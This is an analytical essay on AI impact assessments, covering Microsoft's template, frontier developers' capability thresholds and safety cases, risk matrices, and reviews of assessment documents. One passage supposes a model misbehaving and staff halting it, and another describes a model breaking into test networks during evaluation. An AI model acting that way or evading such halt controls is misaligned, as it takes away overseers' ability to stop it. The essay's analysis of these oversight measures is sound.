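Microsoft published its Responsible AI Impact Assessment template in June 2022, together with the second version of its internal Responsible AI Standard. Like typical AI impact assessments, the template includes prompts about harms, misuse and limitations. More distinctively, it links a team's answers to the requirements in the standard.

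A team lists each intended use of its system and answers a set of questions about that use. Some of the questions determine which of the standard's goals apply. If a Microsoft team had built the council's software, it would have to consider a fairness goal for systems that allocate resources or opportunities, including jobs. The goal is to minimise differences in outcomes between demographic groups. To follow the requirements under that goal, the team would set its own criteria for release and test the system against them.

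The form also asks about "sensitive uses", which include uses that affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, could injure people physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. Hiring would almost certainly qualify. A team that reports a sensitive use must refer it to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for further review. The form ends with a summary of harms and early ideas for mitigating them, a list of the goals that apply, and approval by reviewers.

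Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42005, which appeared three years later.

| Field in Microsoft's template | Similar heading in ISO/IEC 42005 | Possible entry for the hiring software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geographic areas and languages | Geographical area and languages | One city, with applications in English |
| Complexity of the deployment environment | Deployment environment complexity and constraints | Each department's recruiters work differently |
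| Restricted and sensitive uses | Thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses | Hiring affects people's livelihoods |
| Effects of failure and misuse | System failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse | A manager uses the scores to decide promotions |
| Data requirements | Data information and quality | Ten years of past hiring decisions |

The link to internal requirements partly compensates for the weak prompt about "initial ideas" for mitigations, because a team that answers vaguely can still face a specific requirement elsewhere. But if the team leaves out a harm or decides that a goal doesn't apply, it may never have to meet that requirement. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because Microsoft has published the blank form and the standard but not a collection of completed assessments.

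It is unclear whether Microsoft's teams still use the 2022 version, which came out five months before ChatGPT. Its approach of assessing each intended use separately suits the hiring software much better than a general chatbot, because no one could list all of a chatbot's uses.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025) presents a different public template, developed with staff at several companies. It is for researchers, who may need to think about a method's effects before anyone has built a product with it, and is not a newer version of Microsoft's product form.

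### How frontier developers handle severe risks

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, cannot come close to listing every use of their models. For severe risks such as large cyberattacks, many start their assessments from what the model can do. They define a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers particular safeguards, and test whether the model has reached it.

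Suppose a developer worries that its model could break into company networks without human help. It builds 40 realistic test networks and sets the threshold at 10 successful break-ins. The model breaks into 14, so the developer's policy requires it to block hacking requests, limit who can use the model and protect the model's files from theft before releasing it.

In this procedure, the developer chose the test, the limit and the consequence before it saw the result. But the 14 break-ins measure the model's ability, and the risk also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. The model would cross the same threshold whether the developer planned to offer it to 20 vetted security researchers or to everyone on the internet. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for this reason, and add that safeguards are harder to justify when a developer hasn't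 tied them to a concrete account of how the harm would happen.

Older safety-critical industries set limits on the probability of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can defend such figures partly because aircraft and reactors change slowly and have long failure records. A frontier AI developer has much less evidence to draw on, because its next model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

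#### Comparisons with a moving baseline

Many developers also judge "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds compared with a baseline. The idea has precedents, such as a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a competitor's model.

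Comparing each model's risk with that of the previous model can hide a steady increase. If a developer accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after eight releases could be about 2.1 times (1.1⁸) the original level, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, and competition makes it worse if each company uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but the companies would have to agree on one.

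#### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases, and some frontier AI developers have begun to write them.

Suppose a developer's safety case claims that staff could stop a misbehaving model before it did serious damage, and offers as evidence that a halt order takes effect within one minute. That figure would be good evidence for part of the claim, because an outsider could check it by giving a halt order and timing the response. The developer would also need evidence that someone would notice the misbehaviour in time, and that a model couldn't do serious damage in a minute. A reviewer can look for such gaps one claim at a time, which is hard to do when an assessment only rates a risk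 as "medium".

A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them are trying to show that the system is safe enough, whereas impact assessors are supposed to look for harms. Writers who want to release a model may choose favourable evidence, so much depends on whether the reviewer is independent and can say no.

### More precise, or only narrower?

Frontier developers have arguably put risk into a more usable form than most impact assessors have. The policy in the hacking example commits the developer to a response before anyone knows the score, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Reviews at several stages also give a company more than one chance to stop. The council could easily make a similar commitment by deciding in advance that its head of recruitment will suspend use of the scores if the gap exceeds 5 points.

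A more critical interpretation is that these developers have chosen risks that suit laboratory tests. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability thresholds a poor fit for risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. A model could stay below every threshold for hacking or weapons and still cause the council's software to score 30 of every 100 qualified women below the cut-off. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and economic harm, but others doubt that such harms can be expressed well in risk-management terms. The developers also set their own thresholds, as users of ISO/IEC 42005 set their own scales.

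The second reading is right about the coverage, but it doesn't explain why so few general assessments contain a trigger. The gap between women and men is in some ways easier to deal with than a hacking threshold, because the council can count the applicants below its cut-off. Its limit would apply directly to the effect on people, rather than using the model's ability as a stand-in. But the council hasn't decided how large a gap is too large. Women who never applied are harder to account for, because neither counting applicants nor testing the model would find them.

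## Why abstract risks are hard to turn into items that can be checked

The council can set a limit on the gap between women and men because it can count the qualified applicants below its cut-off. Many entries in an assessment start out as vague as "risk of discrimination", and someone has to make them much more specific before an outsider can check them.

An item is auditable if an outsider can test it against evidence. It is actionable if it states what will be done, by whom, by when and under what condition. An item can be one without the other. "The software put 30 of every 100 qualified women below the cut-off" is auditable, but it states no action. "The head of recruitment will suspend the software if it becomes unfair" names an action and a person responsible, but it doesn't define "unfair", so people could disagree indefinitely about whether the condition has been met.

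Some obstacles are practical. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) mentions poor documentation, a lack of standard metrics, and training data that misses the local context, all of which better record-keeping would help with. The theoretical argument is that turning risks into checkable items is hard even for a diligent organisation, because assessors measure something other than the harm, don't know how likely it is, disagree about how bad it is, can't see where people will use the system, and have no agreed limit to compare the risk with. Each of these points has a partial answer.

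### Measuring an impact instead of the harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), argue that impacts are constructs that people agree on so that they have something to evaluate. A harm depends on a person's circumstances, but an impact has to be standard enough to compare across cases. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much more polluted a river would be if a project were built, but don't measure the illnesses or ruined crops that might follow.

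A list of impacts can be accurate and still contain very little information about what happened to people. In 2018 Facebook worked with a consultancy to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence, which they classed as an impact on the right to security. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report didn't mention the refugee crisis that critics said Facebook had contributed to, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

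Developers may also choose a measure because it is convenient. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit by the firm Eticas of a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. The developers chose this outcome because it was the easiest of five candidates to predict. Many children whose rights are severely violated never enter such a programme, sometimes because their cases never reach the agency.

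The model's main result was 0.94 on a measure of ranking, which means that a randomly chosen separated child would have a higher score than a randomly chosen other child about 94% of the time. But at the threshold for sending alerts, the model detected only 73% of separations. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the model would miss roughly 81 of 300. Neither figure covers abuse that the agency never discovered. The institutions that commissioned the audit didn't publish it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the country, so outsiders can't check their account.

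Metcalf and colleagues would keep measurement, but they want people with different expertise, including those a system affects, to bring the measured impacts closer to actual harms. They also want a forum with the power to demand changes. They describe an "assessor's regress", in which the only way to find out whether an assessment has covered the harms is to assess further, and they think a broad consensus in a legitimate forum can end it. That is a sensible rule for when to stop, although a group can agree on a list of harms that leaves out harm to the women who never applied.

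An imperfect measure is also often enough to act on. The council can investigate a 12-point gap without knowing what each rejected woman lost.

### Estimating likelihood without a base rate

To estimate how likely a harm is, assessors need a base rate, meaning how often it happens in similar cases. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes scoring each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, which assessors can do only if they have an estimate of the probability.

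Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that "impact data does not even exist", because developers have no incentive to collect it and deployers often lack the technical capacity. This claim is too sweeping, since their own audits used records of what happened to children and hospital patients. The claim is more convincing for longer-term effects, such as what happens to a family after a benefit payment stops. Public databases of AI incidents don't supply the missing data, because reporting is voluntary and a list of incidents doesn't show how many times people used the systems without an incident.

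Assessors can use expert opinion when data is missing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Such a study can help a government decide which risks to examine first, but it can't establish how often a benefits office's software will wrongly stop a payment. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

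Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, for which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact. One of Fry's examples of risk-based regulation is European meat safety, where inspectors can test for salmonella. There is no comparable test for the effect of chatbots on public debate, for example.

Risk is hardest to measure for rare disasters and new kinds of system. Hiring and benefits systems make thousands of similar decisions, so a trial can measure their error rate within weeks. Even a trial that finds no errors is informative if the assessor reports its size. If none of 300 test claims leads to a wrongly stopped payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the 95% confidence level), or 100 people among 10,000 claimants. An entry of "probably below 1%, based on 300 claims"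 is therefore much more useful than "low".

The entry also needs a date, because a rate measured in January may be wrong by June if the provider has updated the model. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), which argues that organisations lack the evidence for confident decisions about AI, treats whether evidence is still current as one of its basic properties.

### Deciding how bad a harm is

Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that nobody can objectively sort uncertain consequences into severity categories, and that two users may give the same risks opposite ratings. An assessor who imagines a two-week delay might call a stopped benefit payment "minor", while another who imagines an eviction might call it "severe".

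Some of these judgments are built into the software. Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. It is designed to overestimate the danger, and predicted death for 31.2% of men when 17.4% died. This keeps missed cases down to 5 or 6% but causes more false alarms. The designers presumably thought that missing a dying patient was much worse than a false alarm. Most doctors would probably agree, but this is a value judgment, and a nurse who has to answer all the alarms might prefer a different balance.

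According to Fry, the idea of risk always includes a view about whose interests matter, so risk ratings can repeat the priorities of powerful groups. Assessors can partly address this by writing down what their ratings mean, for example by replacing "severe" with "a payment stops for more than 14 days" or "someone loses their home". People may still disagree about how to rank those outcomes, but they can check which one happened. Specific descriptions don't resolve Fry's complaint about exclusion, because the same people may still be writing them.

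### How a risk matrix can reverse the order of two risks

Suppose assessors do agree on likelihood and severity. They can still lose information when they enter their estimates in a risk matrix.

A simple risk matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. A risk rates high if both scores are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity.

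| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly stopped payments | 0.49 | 0.95 | Medium | 0.466 |
| Lost documents | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.260 |

A manager who followed the ratings would deal with the lost documents first, even though the expected loss from stopped payments is about 1.8 times as large. The likelihood of stopped payments is just under the cut-off, and the rating does not reflect how far their severity is above it. The "severity-first" approach that Gasiola and colleagues prefer would also put stopped payments first, so the matrix ranks the two risks in the wrong order under either approach.

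Cox describes a related problem, range compression, in which a matrix gives the same rating to very different risks. A risk with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 1 would get the same "high" rating as the lost documents, although its expected loss is almost four times as large. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

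The worst results occur when common harms are mild and rare harms are grave. Consider three risks with these likelihoods and severities:

- 0.10 and 0.65, which gives a medium rating and an expected loss of 0.065
- 0.375 and 0.375, which gives a low rating and an expected loss of 0.141
- 0.65 and 0.10, which gives a medium rating and an expected loss of 0.065

The risk with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating, so tossing a coin to choose between it and either of the others would work better than following the ratings. Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, this pattern is quite common.

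Careless design adds to these errors. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured risk matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

A matrix can rank risks just as wrongly when nobody has numerical estimates, and the error is then harder to notice. Yet people praise matrices most when they have little or no data, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which matrices were not always easier to understand than text, though better labels helped. An assessor who wants to keep the matrix can at least put the estimates and their uncertainty next to the rating.

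### When the provider doesn't know the setting

Suppose a provider reports that its fraud software catches 80% of fraudulent benefit claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In a town where 100 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, the software flags 80 fraudulent claims and 45 honest ones, so 36% of its flags are wrong. In a town where only 10 of every 1,000 are fraudulent, it flags 8 fraudulent claims and about 50 honest ones, so about 86% of its flags are wrong. The provider's figures are correct in both towns, but officers should give a flag less weight in the second.

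The provider may also never have tested the software on some of the people it affects. The developers of the child-welfare model left 16- and 17-year-olds out of its training and testing, but the system still scored them. In the Robot Laura audit, which used 2,874 records from one hospital, positive predictions were correct for 67.9% of men aged 18 to 39 and 39.3% of women in the same age group. That result might not apply at other hospitals, because each hospital's medical team negotiates the vital-sign thresholds that trigger an alert.

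This is a good argument against relying on the provider's assessment, but the deployer can still measure local results. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* separates the definitions and severity thresholds, which auditors reuse, from the data and findings for a particular system. A small benefits office may not have the staff to measure local results, so its contract could require the provider to help.

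### When nobody has set the limit

Deciding what level of risk is tolerable is one of five tasks that Julia Black and Robert Baldwin consider essential to risk-based regulation, according to Fry. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Most AI rules leave the equivalent decision to the organisation, which benefits from a generous limit.

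Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator can't decide on its own what an assessment should include, because it knows too little about the systems and the people they affect. This argument supports letting others add to the regulator's list, but it is a weaker objection to the regulator setting a maximum for something everyone already agrees to count.

Setting a limit on the wrong measure can still give false reassurance. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software, based on overall ratios between groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that software can pass this audit and still be biased against particular groups at particular stages of hiring.

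Until a law sets a limit, an organisation can set its own before it sees the results and publish its reasons.

### From "risk of discrimination" to an item someone can check

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to flag claims for possible fraud and stops payment while an officer investigates. Its assessment contains the entry "risk of discrimination: medium".

In one quarter, the software wrongly flags 320 of the 8,000 claimants born in the country, or 4%. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 2,000 born abroad, or 9%. The ratio between the two rates is 2.25. The office could replace its entry with this:

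| Part of the item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Metric | The share of claimants in each group whom the software wrongly flags, and the higher share divided by the lower |
| Data source | The log of flags, matched to closed investigations and appeal decisions. An independent reviewer also rechecks 200 random cases in which the officer agreed with the flag |
| Limit | A ratio of 1.25, and a share of 5% in either group |
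| Owner | The head of benefit payments |
| Date | 15 July 2027 for the quarter from January to March, then every three months |
| Consequence | If either figure is over its limit, the owner switches off the flags within five working days and restores the payments they stopped. The software stays off until the internal auditor confirms that a new test meets both limits |

An outsider with the data can recalculate the shares, see that the office has broken both limits, and find out whether the head of payments switched off the flags on time, none of which they could do when the risk was only rated "medium".

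The office needs both limits because it could meet the limit on the ratio by treating the larger group worse. If the software wrongly flagged 576 people born in the country instead of 320, their rate would rise to 7.2% and the ratio would fall to 1.25, but nobody would be better off. That change would not help the office meet the 5% limit.

The item also needs a rule for small numbers. With 10,000 claimants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.9 to 2.7, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. An office one-twentieth the size might wrongly flag 16 of 400 people in one group and 9 of 100 in the other. The ratio would again be 2.25, but the interval would run from about 1.0 to 4.9. That office should probably combine several quarters of data before drawing a conclusion, and look at the individual cases in the meantime.

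### What the number leaves out

Every wrong flag counts the same, whatever its consequences. A claimant with savings may barely notice a stopped payment, while another misses the rent and loses her home. The 9% could also be an average of 3% for people who speak the local language well and 15% for those who don't.

A more difficult problem is that the office learns about many of its mistakes through appeals. Suppose 60 of the 180 people wrongly flagged in the smaller group miss the deadline or lose their appeals. The office then records only 120 mistakes, and the rate appears to be 6%. Making appeals harder could lower the recorded rate further, even if the office made just as many mistakes. The independent reviewer should catch some of the missing cases, but only if the files contain enough information to show that the officer was wrong.

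The office could add more measures, such as how many days people went without money and how many people fell behind on rent. It could also interview claimants, who might mention a harm no one had thought to count. But it would still miss people who stopped claiming because they feared an investigation, unless it looked for them.

The limit is also a choice. With the same data, an office would pass if it allowed a gap of up to five percentage points, since 9 minus 4 is 5. It would also pass if it applied the four-fifths rule to the shares of people not wrongly flagged, because 91% divided by 96% is about 95%, above the required 80%. The Robot Laura audit used a target band of 0.8 to 1.25 for its ratios, so there is a precedent for a limit of 1.25, but the precedent doesn't show that this limit is fair to benefit claimants.

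Meeting both limits also doesn't guarantee less harm overall. If the software wrongly flagged exactly 5% of each group, it would flag 400 people in one and 100 in the other, for the same total of 500 as before. Some people would call that fairer, while others would point out that 80 more people born in the country had lost their payments, and the data can't show which view is right.

### Two recent attempts

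*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* reports that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist and that almost all of them only list risks. It shows how an auditor can go further by following one risk, leaks of personal data, through to a grade.

The test measured how often GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, revealed email addresses that someone had put in its prompt. Given no examples of a model disclosing such data, it revealed them in 0% of trials, compared with 51% when given one example and 84% when given three. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the worst result determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. An average of 45% would have hidden the most useful finding, which is that a single example was enough to raise the rate from 0% to 51%.

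Eticas's thresholds contain value judgments, which it explains. The highest severity starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for data in the prompt and 30% for data the model memorised in training. The second threshold is lower because people in the training data have no awareness of the exposure, whereas users who typed something in have some. Someone could reasonably argue for 10% instead, and Eticas calls the thresholds a first-pass calibration.

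This improves on "privacy risk: high", but it covers only part of the problem. The figures come from a public benchmark, not from a system in use. Eticas publishes the complete method only for this risk and withholds the thresholds for the others. For example, its entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups gives a definition and four ways the risk can appear, including worse service for some groups, but no thresholds. The benefits office could use the definition but would have to find a threshold elsewhere. A grade of E is also auditable but not actionable until someone adds an owner, a date and a consequence.

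*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes fixed rules for turning evidence about a system's security controls into a rating. The same evidence would always produce the same rating, which would remove one source of disagreement between assessors. This approach suits security because assessors can often check directly whether a control is in place. However, a fixed rule can be consistently wrong, as Canada's scoring shows.

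### How an audit can comply and still be inadequate

Forensic laboratories in the US use software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, and each laboratory must test, or audit, the software before using it in casework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these audits with ASB 018, a standard published in 2020. It concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's aims.

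One aim is to establish which DNA samples the software can handle reliably. This matters in court, where federal judges have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested. But none of the five audits used the failures it found to rule out any type of sample. The standard uses the term "limitations" without defining it or requiring the laboratory to state any.

The reports contained plenty of numbers. Maryland's state police laboratory recorded false negatives of up to 16% and false positives of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The laboratory hadn't said beforehand what it expected, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure. The standard mentions "predetermined specifications" in a definition, but its requirement is only to "address" accuracy and related measures.

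The audits also didn't always reproduce the conditions of real casework. An analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in a sample. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some false negatives followed. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which analysts don't know in a real case, so their tests left out an error that was common in the New York audit.

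Jin and colleagues interpreted the requirements as permissively as they could. Three of the audits were older than the standard, only one claimed to comply with it, and 91 US laboratories use the same software. The study therefore shows what the wording allows, not how often laboratories take advantage of it. The finding is still a useful warning for anyone who writes an assessment form, because "consider the risk of discrimination" has the same weakness as "address accuracy". A team can do it in a five-minute conversation. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must act, the minimum they must do and the steps in between.

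### Whether precision is the right goal

Some people would say that trying to turn abstract risks into checkable items is misplaced, because an assessment is mainly a way to get people to think together before it is too late. Stahl and colleagues take roughly this view, and ECNL's guide treats a rights assessment as a structured discussion. Julian Talbot (2018) defends even the risk matrix on these grounds. He accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop.

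A benefits officer is more likely to learn about missed rent payments from talking with claimants than from a table of error rates. A precise target can also end discussion too early, because once the office has promised a ratio of 1.25, its staff may work on the ratio and stop asking what else is going wrong.

But a vague entry can end a discussion too. Everyone at a meeting can agree to rate a risk "medium" while one person means a few late payments and another means evictions. If they had to choose between a limit of 5% and one of 2%, they would find out they disagreed. And a good discussion doesn't commit anyone to act on it six months later, when the software may be saving money and the people who objected may have moved to other jobs.

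Galdon Clavell and Magaard offer some evidence from medicine for committing to a measure of success in advance. In 2005, medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share that reported positive outcomes was 57% before registration became mandatory and 8% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, and a clinical trial is very different from a benefits office. Still, the large drop suggests that people who can choose their measure of success after seeing the data will often choose one that shows a positive result.

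An auditable item doesn't have to be a number, so the two goals conflict less than they seem to. The office has no good way to measure how many people are too frightened to claim, but it could commit its head of payments to interview 30 people who abandoned their claims, publish what they said by 30 September, and respond in writing to every problem that more than one of them raised. An outsider could check whether this had been done, and the interviews might show that the office had been counting the wrong thing.

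## What reviews of assessment documents have found

Several groups of researchers have collected published assessment forms and guides and compared their contents. These reviews can show what the documents contain, such as whether they mention outside verification, but not whether anyone fills in the forms carefully or changes a system as a result. The four main reviews all appeared before 2025, and some of the forms they cover have since changed.

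### How 181 documents became 38

Stahl and colleagues carried out the first systematic review. No database collects AI impact assessments, so they searched in several ways. They found 122 papers in four academic databases. They also checked the first 50 results from three search engines, followed up references, wrote to 242 organisations that worked on AI and posted requests on eight mailing lists. They stopped adding documents on 9 September 2021.

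The search produced 181 documents. The team kept only those that proposed an assessment of AI and gave practical guidance on doing one. This excluded about three quarters of them, mostly because they were about using AI to assess something else, such as environmental effects, or were about AI impact assessments but contained no instructions for carrying one out. After a closer reading, the team excluded five of the remaining 43, which left 38.

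Universities and other academic institutions produced 16 of the remaining 38, public bodies 9, civil society groups 5, companies or industry bodies 5, and standards or professional bodies 3. Some were short blog posts, while others were long reports, online surveys or spreadsheets. Some of the academic proposals, the largest group, may never have been used.

The team then coded the documents, labelling passages by topic. They began with eight broad topics, such as purpose, timeframe and transparency, and added narrower ones as they read. In total they labelled 3,975 passages using 44 codes. To test whether they applied the codes consistently, they first compared their coding of two well-known documents. They measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of coders scored between 0.65 and 0.79, which is respectable. But the team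 then divided up the documents, so we know less about how consistently they coded the other 36. Long documents also supplied more passages, and Stahl and colleagues warn against reading too much into the totals.

### Where the 38 documents agree and differ

The documents agree most about the outline of the process. Most describe a series of steps built around a questionnaire or checklist, then suggest mitigations. Many tell the assessor to involve stakeholders. The documents also broadly agree that an organisation should repeat the assessment as the system changes.

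The documents differ more in the harms they cover. The review gives few exact counts, but it cites the documents that discuss each issue, so counting those citations shows roughly how many cover it.

| Issue | Documents cited, out of 38 |
| --- | --- |
| Human rights | 21 |
| Ethics, including bias and fairness | 17 |
| Data protection and privacy | 14 |
| Security of the AI system | 9 |
| Safety of people | 7 |
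| Environmental effects | 3 |

Only one or two documents mention effects on employment. Only one distinguishes between short-, medium- and long-term risks, which can differ. Because of the council's hiring software, qualified women miss interviews straight away. Ten years later, the council might also have fewer women in senior posts, and an assessor who looked only at this year's interviews wouldn't predict that.

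The documents also differ on who should carry out the assessment. Some assign it to a team inside the organisation, some to an outside body and some to both. Several note that an internal team may have a conflict of interest.

All of the assessment documents include transparency as a value, but the term varies in meaning. It can refer to access to the source code, a role for users in the design, or a general explanation of how the system works. Stahl and colleagues expected the documents to specify how open the assessment itself should be, but most of what they report under transparency concerns the AI system. The two are separate, since the council could explain its scoring to every applicant and still keep its assessment secret.

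Few documents mention any penalty for failing to do an assessment. Most try to persuade organisations by describing the benefits of doing one, such as better systems and a competitive advantage. Most start from the benefits of AI and present the assessment as a way to keep them while managing the downsides. Stahl and colleagues worry that this can keep people from asking whether the world would be better off without a particular system. They also warn that a company could use an assessment for "ethics washing", which means looking responsible while avoiding regulation.

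Stahl and colleagues combine steps from across their sample into a baseline process, which they offer to regulators and critics as a yardstick. One step is to look for a suitable existing template before writing a new one, which might at least slow the growth in the number of templates. Nobody had shown that following this process, or the documents it draws on, leads to better systems. Stahl and colleagues say it is unclear whether assessments deliver the benefits their designers promise.

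They do describe a study that suggests a way to find out. A parole board introduced computer forecasts gradually, so a researcher could compare decisions made with and without them. The researcher examined whether the forecasts changed how many prisoners the board released, which kinds it released, and how many were later arrested. A government could study impact assessments similarly by requiring them in some departments before others and comparing the resulting systems.

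### What older kinds of assessment include

In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman asked whether AI ethics tools use the methods that assessors in older fields rely on. They collected 169 documents between May 2019 and December 2020 and kept the 39 that offered a practical tool. They classified 16 as impact assessments, 16 as audits and 7 as technical or design tools, such as software that tests for bias.

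The sample overlaps with that of Stahl and colleagues. Both include the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal, an article by Mantelero from the same year, and a checklist by the European Commission's expert group on AI. Where the two reviews agree, it is partly because they cover some of the same documents.

For the comparison, Ayling and Chapman studied earlier practice in areas such as the environment, privacy, human rights and finance, and used it to list ten components that an impact assessment can have.

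| Component | What it involves | Assessments that include it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist or questionnaire | Answering set questions about the project | 16 |
| Risk assessment | Rating possible harms, often with scores or colours | 10 |
| Governance process | Following internal procedures that leave a record | 7 |
| Participation process | Involving the public in planning and reviewing the assessment | 5 |
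| Procurement process | Assessing a system before buying it | 5 |
| Baseline study | Measuring conditions before the project starts | 1 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Comparing economic costs with benefits | 1 |
| Expert committee | Getting evidence from specialists | 1 |
| Life-cycle assessment | Calculating a product's effects on health or the environment | 0 |
| Change measurement | Measuring what the project changed | 0 |

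The lack of baseline studies is a serious problem because, without one, the council can't tell whether its software made things better or worse for qualified applicants. The software now puts 30 of every 100 qualified women and 18 of every 100 qualified men below the cut-off. If recruiters previously overlooked 35 of every 100 qualified women and 20 of every 100 qualified men, the software has helped both groups and narrowed the gap between them from 15 points to 12. If recruiters overlooked only 10 in each group, the software has created the whole gap.

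The people affected by a system also had very little part in the process. Only two of the 39 tools gave users or customers a role in applying the tool. Three gave any role to the groups that Ayling and Chapman call "voiceless", such as refugees and disabled people, and in two of those, the groups only received the results. About 30 tools involved developers.

Outside verification was almost as rare. Ayling and Chapman count five tools with an external element. They give the total there as 35 tools, although their sample has 39. The count of five overstates outside verification because it includes tools such as an incident database, which let outsiders read about AI systems without anyone checking an assessment. Only the standards from the IEEE, an engineering association, required external verification.

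A small team did the coding, and the documents used "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely, so other researchers might have sorted some tools differently. That wouldn't much change the finding that baseline studies and life-cycle assessment were almost entirely absent. A better objection is that a missing component matters only if it would have helped. Environmental assessments usually include public participation, but Ayling and Chapman point out that the field has no clear definition of it, and a poorly attended meeting may achieve nothing.

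They also describe the tools as voluntary self-regulation. This was too broad, because their sample includes Canada's AIA, which was already compulsory for federal departments.

### Whether the tools recommend unsuitable methods

A form can include every component and still give bad advice. In *Risky Analysis*, written for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined whether tools from governments and international organisations point people towards measurement methods that researchers have criticised. They surveyed more than 30 tools and related documents and reviewed in detail the 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool, which is wider than impact assessments and includes software, purchasing rules and general guidance. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME.

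Kaye and Dixon object to software that applies the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, which is used in US hiring, in other countries or to other kinds of decision. In 2023, the head of the US federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law warned that even in US hiring, smaller differences can amount to unlawful discrimination.

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining why a model produced a particular result. SHAP adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1951 idea for dividing credit among the players in a game. It treats each piece of information about a person as a player and gives it a number for how much it raised or lowered the result.

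Those numbers depend on how the analyst defines the players. Suppose the council's software scores an applicant 16 points below average, taking off 10 points for a career break and 6 for having no degree. If her data records the break in two places, SHAP could assign 5 points to each entry, and the missing degree would look like the main reason for her low score. If the analyst merged the two entries, the break would get all 10 points and rank as the main reason.

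LIME randomly varies the data around a single case and uses the results to build a simpler model of the decision. Because the variations are random, running it twice on the same case can produce two different explanations. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate LIME.

Users may not notice such problems. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools. Many couldn't accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

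The 39% figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because a brief mention counts the same as a method built into software.

| Tool | How a criticised method appears |
| --- | --- |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | The software includes a SHAP component |
| Data science handbook (Inter-American Development Bank) | A workbook section covers Shapley values |
| Catalogue of tools (OECD) | 15 entries, of which 12 relate to SHAP, LIME or similar methods |
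| Veritas (Singapore's financial regulator) | One document refers to the four-fifths rule; an earlier one suggests SHAP or LIME but warns that they may introduce bias |
| Standard purchasing terms (Chile) | The terms mention LIME as a possible explanation tool |
| Responsible AI approach document (India) | The text mentions SHAP and LIME |
| AI accountability framework (US Government Accountability Office) | The text gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |

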